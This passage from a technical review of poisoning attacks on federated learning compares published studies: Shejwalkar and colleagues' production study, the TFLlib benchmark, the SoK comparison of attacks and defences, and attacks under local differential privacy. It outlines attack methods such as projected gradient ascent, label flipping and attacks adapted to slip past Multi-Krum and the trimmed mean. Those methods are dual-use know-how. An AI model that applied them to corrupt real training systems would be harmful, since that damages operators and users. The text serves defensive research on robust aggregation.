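When 0.01% of clients are malicious, a training run of 500 rounds has, on average, two or three rounds with a malicious client, and about one run in 12 has none. Two malicious clients meet in the same round only about once in 80,000 rounds, so attacks that need several at once lose much of their effect. Fang and colleagues' attack on Krum, for instance, relies on several malicious clients sending near-copies of one model, but at this rate a malicious client is almost always the only one in its round.

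A low share of malicious clients does not protect a server that takes the plain mean of client updates, because one malicious client can set the mean to any value. Random client selection then only determines how long it takes before this first happens.

### The production study and its two attacks

Shejwalkar and colleagues set the assumptions of five earlier papers, including one by two of themselves, against what they consider practical for phone networks:

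| Setting | Earlier papers | Phone networks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | 50 to 100 | 1,000 to 10 billion |
| Selected per round | all | a small fraction |
| Malicious share, data poisoning | 20–50% | at most 0.1% |
| Malicious share, model poisoning | 20–50% | at most 0.01% |
| False data per malicious client | about as much as an honest client's data | up to 100 times as much |

The limit is lower for model poisoning because the attacker has to break into each device, whereas data poisoning only requires feeding it false data. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients would control 250 million phones. Even 0.01% would be 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at the $25 per device that Shejwalkar and colleagues quote. The attacker would still have to break into the phones and keep the malicious code compatible with the app. Shejwalkar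 and colleagues point out that a team with those skills could turn to bank fraud or ransomware instead.

These limits come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from measured attacks. They also depend on the operator keeping out fake clients. If it cannot, an attacker like PoisonedFL's may reach a much larger share. Shejwalkar and colleagues answer that an operator with millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before deploying federated learning.

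For model poisoning, they designed **projected gradient ascent** (PGA):

1. The attacker trains the current global model in reverse on its own clean data, so that each step raises the loss. The difference from the global model is the malicious update $\Delta'$.
2. It scales $\Delta'$ to the average length of the honest updates it knows.
3. It tries different multiples of the result and keeps the one that moves the aggregate farthest from the honest average.

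The attack keeps the objective from *Manipulating the Byzantine* but takes its direction from the model's loss instead of a list of three candidates. The direction therefore adapts to the model and the data, although the attacker still optimises only the length. As printed, the algorithm never updates its record of the best distance, so it would always return the largest multiple, which is presumably a misprint. When the server aggregates with the mean, the attacker skips the search and multiplies the update by a number such as $10^{20}$. Under norm bounding, the attacker scales the update to exactly the permitted length.

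For data poisoning, the attacker chooses a false dataset $D_p$. A malicious client trains on it, and the server then aggregates the resulting update, so the problem has two nested responses ($\bar\Delta$ is again the honest average):

$$\max_{D_p}\;\bigl\lVert \bar\Delta - A(\Delta',\dots,\Delta',\,\Delta_{f+1},\dots,\Delta_n)\bigr\rVert \quad\text{with}\quad \Delta' = \operatorname{Train}(D_p, w_t) - w_t .$$

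Shejwalkar and colleagues use label flipping instead of solving this problem, because they regard back-gradient optimisation as too slow and AT²FL as an attack on a different kind of system. The static version replaces each label with a fixed counterpart, so with ten classes 0 becomes 9 and 1 becomes 8. The dynamic version trains a surrogate model and gives each example the label to which this model assigns the lowest probability. It works less well if the surrogate and the global model have different architectures.

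Finally, the attacker chooses how much flipped data to use, and can create extra examples by adding noise to existing ones. More flipped data makes the update longer and more harmful, which suits an attack on the mean. Multi-Krum discards long updates, so against this rule the attacker tries datasets between half and three times the size of an honest client's and keeps the most harmful one.

### Results under the plain mean

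The tests covered three datasets. FEMNIST had 34,000 clients, which Shejwalkar and colleagues created by splitting each of 3,400 writers into ten, and the server selected 50 per round for 500 rounds. CIFAR10 had 1,000 clients and Purchase had 5,000, with 25 selected per round. The data were non-IID. The introduction to the study gives these accuracies under the mean:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% malicious | Model poisoning, 0.01% malicious |
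|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The results section gives different figures for FEMNIST, with accuracy starting at 82.3% and falling by about 5 points under data poisoning but only about 2 under model poisoning. The introduction's figures look more plausible because they show model poisoning doing more harm on all three datasets, as one would expect when each malicious update is practically unlimited. The study also later describes data poisoning on FEMNIST as negligible with similar amounts of false data, which fits a loss of 2 points better than one of 5.

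Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even the mean is highly robust in practice, contrary to the usual view that a single malicious client can ruin the model. Their evidence is weak because they measure the best accuracy in any round, yet they say that the model stops learning as soon as the server selects one malicious client. With 0.01% malicious clients and 50 clients selected per round, this happens after 200 rounds on average. The reported accuracy is therefore mostly that of the best model before that point, and the final model is useless. The server could recover only by detecting the collapse and restoring an earlier model, which is easy after such a large update but is a defence in addition to the mean.

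This would also make the results depend heavily on luck, since a malicious client might first be selected in round 20 or round 400. That may explain the two sets of FEMNIST figures. It is unclear how the smaller datasets were handled, because 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client. Shejwalkar and colleagues may have drawn the malicious participants at random in each round instead of fixing them in advance.

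They argue that untargeted attacks deserve attention because a fall in accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82% would matter commercially. The losses of 9 or 10 points on Purchase and FEMNIST are larger than that, so they are not small by the same standard.

### Norm bounding and costlier rules

The case for robust rules is much stronger. Under norm bounding, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, no attack reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point on any of the three datasets at realistic shares of malicious clients. In most settings, this held even with 1% malicious clients.

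Norm bounding did about as well as Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean and needs far less computation. For $n$ updates with $d$ parameters, its computing time grows with $dn$, whereas Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates and needs time proportional to $dn^2$. A large deployment may select 5,000 clients per round, which makes about 12.5 million pairs. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean did no better than norm bounding even when the share of malicious clients was high. With 10% malicious clients, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy than norm bounding on FEMNIST and about as much on CIFAR10.

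In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients, norm bounding lost up to 5 points, while Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost nothing. PoisonedFL exploits this weakness, but it was developed after Shejwalkar and colleagues ran their tests. Nobody has established how much damage it could do with one malicious client every 200 rounds.

Against data poisoning, they recommend an even simpler measure, capping how much data each client may use. An honest FEMNIST client has about 20 images, while the strongest data poisoning attack used 20,000. The cap matters even more if the server weights clients by their number of examples, as in the original federated averaging. A client with 20,000 images would then have about 95% of the weight in a round of 50 clients.

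### Worst cases and small federations

Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that earlier papers chose large malicious shares to study worst cases. Such studies are useful because a proof that covers 25% malicious clients also covers 0.01%, provided its other assumptions hold, whereas a test at 0.01% does not show what would happen if an attacker gained control of millions of phones at once. Strong attacks also expose faults in an aggregation rule that weak ones leave hidden. *SoK* objects that their production study leaves the effect of larger malicious groups unclear, but it also states, incorrectly, that the study covers only model poisoning.

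The figures for phone networks also do not apply to federations of organisations. In a federation of five hospitals, one malicious hospital makes up 20% of the clients, so the supposedly unrealistic shares of malicious clients in the older literature are the smallest possible. All five hospitals normally take part in every round, so random selection gives no protection.

Shejwalkar and colleagues treat this case separately and consider model poisoning implausible because organisations sign contracts, maintain their software professionally and risk prosecution. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on motives rather than experiments, and it does not rule out a single dishonest employee with access to the training system. They did test data poisoning by the customers or patients of 50 organisations. It had almost no effect, even with mean aggregation, whether the malicious people were spread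 evenly or concentrated in a few organisations.

### A benchmark with slow phones and lost connections

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, studied the same question with a new test system, TFLlib. (They are not the group that attacked federated rank learning.) They also surveyed 14 software platforms for federated learning and found that 11 list no defence against poisoning. The other three offer Krum, and two of them also offer Bulyan. This selection is unfortunate because Krum greatly reduces accuracy on non-IID data even when nobody attacks.

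TFLlib adds complications that most tests omit. Slow devices train for fewer epochs, and clients with bad connections may fail to deliver their updates. Its six datasets include images, text and tabular data, and the models range from simple networks to transformers. Malicious clients see one another's updates but not those of honest clients. Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker who waited for the honest updates would have to wait for the slowest client and might miss the deadline.

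The tests measure accuracy as an average over the last tenth of the rounds, together with its spread. This average would show that a model had collapsed, which the best round's accuracy could hide, and it does not depend on a single round that may be unusually good or bad, as the last round's accuracy does.

Under these conditions, attacks became less stable and depended more on the dataset. Several attacks that had seemed reliably strong in idealised tests either stopped working or visibly damaged the model's ordinary performance. Chen and colleagues conclude that idealised tests often overstate the risk.

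They use 100 clients, select ten per round, and treat an attacker who controls 1–10% of all clients as realistic. That share is still at least 100 times the limit for model poisoning in Shejwalkar and colleagues' production study. They also overstate how hard it is to sustain an attack, putting the chance of attacking in five consecutive rounds at 0.001%. This is correct for one particular client. If ten of the 100 clients are malicious, at least one of them takes part in about two thirds of all rounds, and the chance of five such rounds in a row is about 13%.

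Two further choices make the attacks look weaker. First, the server uses plain federated averaging with no defence, but attacks such as Min-Max limit their malicious updates to evade one. Second, Chen and colleagues forbid malicious clients to scale up their updates, arguing that scaling lowers ordinary accuracy and so reveals the attack. That makes sense for backdoors, but an untargeted attack is meant to lower accuracy, and with no defence in place an attacker would have little reason to limit the updates.

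### Fifteen attacks against seventeen defences

*SoK* instead compares many methods under the same conditions, combining 15 attacks and 17 defences with two datasets, two training algorithms and two ways of splitting the data, for 2,040 settings in all. It uses a small network for MNIST and the larger ResNet-18 for CIFAR10. Every client takes part in every round.

The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the defences, when clients send one gradient per round.

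| Attack | MNIST, IID | MNIST, non-IID | CIFAR10, IID | CIFAR10, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 93.7 | 74.7 | 63.0 |
| Random noise | 58.0 | 66.2 | 52.1 | 42.8 |
| Reversed sign | 51.5 | 42.3 | 57.8 | 44.9 |
| LIE | 88.7 | 31.6 | 74.4 | 57.7 |
| Fang | 67.6 | 45.9 | 53.3 | 29.1 |
| Min-Max | 87.2 | 27.6 | 67.1 | 49.9 |
| Min-Sum | 87.9 | 26.0 | 66.8 | 50.6 |

A different attack did the most damage in each column. Min-Sum was the strongest on non-IID MNIST, where honest updates are more spread out and the attack can move further from them, but one of the weakest when the same images were IID. Among the optimised attacks, Fang's was the best overall, which reverses the ranking in Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's paper. It was also the slowest, with a training round taking 97 times as long as without an attack, because the attacker has to run Krum repeatedly.

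When clients trained for several epochs per round, Min-Max and Min-Sum hardly affected CIFAR10 accuracy, lowering it by about one point on average over both data splits. Fang's attack still lowered it by about 14 points.

The good average results for random noise and reversed signs need careful interpretation because the 17 defences include several that barely filter anything, and crude attacks do enormous damage against those. *SoK* notes that Krum and the median stop both attacks effectively. An attacker who faces a particular defence cares about the best attack on that defence, which a ranking by averages does not identify.

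The same tests show how defences compare. The accuracies below are averages over the model poisoning attacks, which are untargeted, and the success rates are averages over the targeted attacks, most of which plant backdoors.

| Rule | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR10 | Targeted success, MNIST | Targeted success, CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
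| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Norm bounding | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| Divide-and-conquer | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |

For untargeted attacks, this supports the production study, even though the malicious shares were far above what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. Norm bounding did better on average than Krum, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. FLTrust and divide-and-conquer, which are more elaborate, did better still, but FLTrust needs clean data on the server, and divide-and-conquer took 735 times as long as plain averaging.

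The results were the opposite for targeted attacks. Norm bounding was hardly better than no defence, while Krum and Multi-Krum blocked most of the targeted attacks, although they had done worse than the mean against untargeted attacks on MNIST. A server operator who chose a rule based on only one type of attack would therefore choose the wrong rule for the other.

*SoK* also varied the share of malicious clients on MNIST from 10% to 48%. Accuracy fell by about 35 points under Krum but by only about one point under FLTrust and divide-and-conquer.

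### Tests under local differential privacy

All these experiments assume that honest clients send their true updates. Some systems instead have each client add random noise first, so that the server cannot learn much about any single training example. The formal version is local differential privacy. A randomised procedure $M$ satisfies it with privacy budget $\varepsilon$ if, for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ that differ in one example and any output $y$,

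$$\Pr[M(x)=y]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')=y].$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means strong privacy and a lot of noise. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tests on three protocols whether this noise also weakens malicious updates. In LDPSGD, clients clip the gradient of each example and add Gaussian noise. PrivateFL works similarly but gives each client a private layer that adjusts the client's data. In LDP-FL, clients replace each parameter with one of two permitted values, chosen at random so that the expected value equals the original parameter.

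Their simplest attack trains in reverse, like PGA. A stronger one estimates the honest models, picks a harmful target model and solves for the update that moves the average to that target, much as Wei and colleagues did. The attacker can add the required noise to its update or leave it out. The table gives error rates in per cent with two malicious clients out of 20 and no robust aggregation rule. The CIFAR10 model is ResNet-18.

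| Protocol and dataset | No attack | Random updates | Reverse training, with noise | Reverse training, no noise | Target model, with noise | Target model, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDPSGD, MNIST | 5.2 | 30.9 | 84.7 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 88.7 |
| LDPSGD, CIFAR10 | 36.8 | 54.0 | 60.6 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| LDP-FL, MNIST | 11.3 | 56.3 | 64.1 | 88.3 | 89.1 | 87.2 |
| LDP-FL, CIFAR10 | 21.7 | 31.6 | 53.5 | 51.9 | 86.0 | 84.8 |

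The noise gave no real protection. An attacker with a target model could apply the noise and still push the error close to 90%, the level of random guessing.

In LDP-FL, the noise even helps the attacker. If honest parameters lie within a distance $r$ of some centre $c$, the two permitted values are

$$c \pm r\,\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.75$, the privacy budget for MNIST, the two values lie $2.8r$ from the centre. Honest clients' values fall on both sides and largely cancel out, but malicious clients can all choose the same side. Stronger privacy moves the two values farther apart, which gives each malicious client more influence.

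Wang and colleagues then tested the attacks against robust aggregation rules. With 15% malicious clients on Fashion-MNIST, the original attacks raised the error under Multi-Krum only from about 22% to at most 31%. They therefore adapted the attack so that, after each step of reverse training, the attacker moves its model back into the region that the rule accepts. For Multi-Krum, this region is a ball around the geometric median of the honest models, the point with the smallest total distance to them. For the trimmed mean, it is the range of honest values that survive trimming. With 15% malicious clients, the adapted attack raised the error above 60% under Multi-Krum for LDPSGD and PrivateFL, and to as much as 90% under the trimmed mean on MNIST. LDP-FL with Multi-Krum was more resistant on the two simpler datasets, where a serious effect required 20–25% malicious clients.

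The adapted attacker sees all honest reports, supposedly by eavesdropping on connections to the server. Wang and colleagues call this practical and cite the production study as a precedent, but in that study Shejwalkar and colleagues gave the attacker only the malicious clients' own data, because they considered any further access unrealistic. The tests use 20 clients that all take part in every round, which resembles a small group of organisations much more than a phone network.

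Two of the protocols, LDPSGD and PrivateFL, also had weak privacy in the main tests, with privacy budgets of 13 on MNIST and 85 on CIFAR10. A budget of 13 allows one example to change the probability of an output by a factor of more than 400,000. When Wang and colleagues lowered the budget to 0.75 on MNIST, 5–10% malicious clients were enough for a highly effective attack, even under robust rules. Uneven data made Multi-Krum easier to defeat, but the trimmed mean sometimes resisted attacks better when the data was very uneven than when it was moderately uneven. Wang and colleagues suggest that a malicious client with very uneven data produces lopsided updates, which the trimmed mean is more likely to remove.
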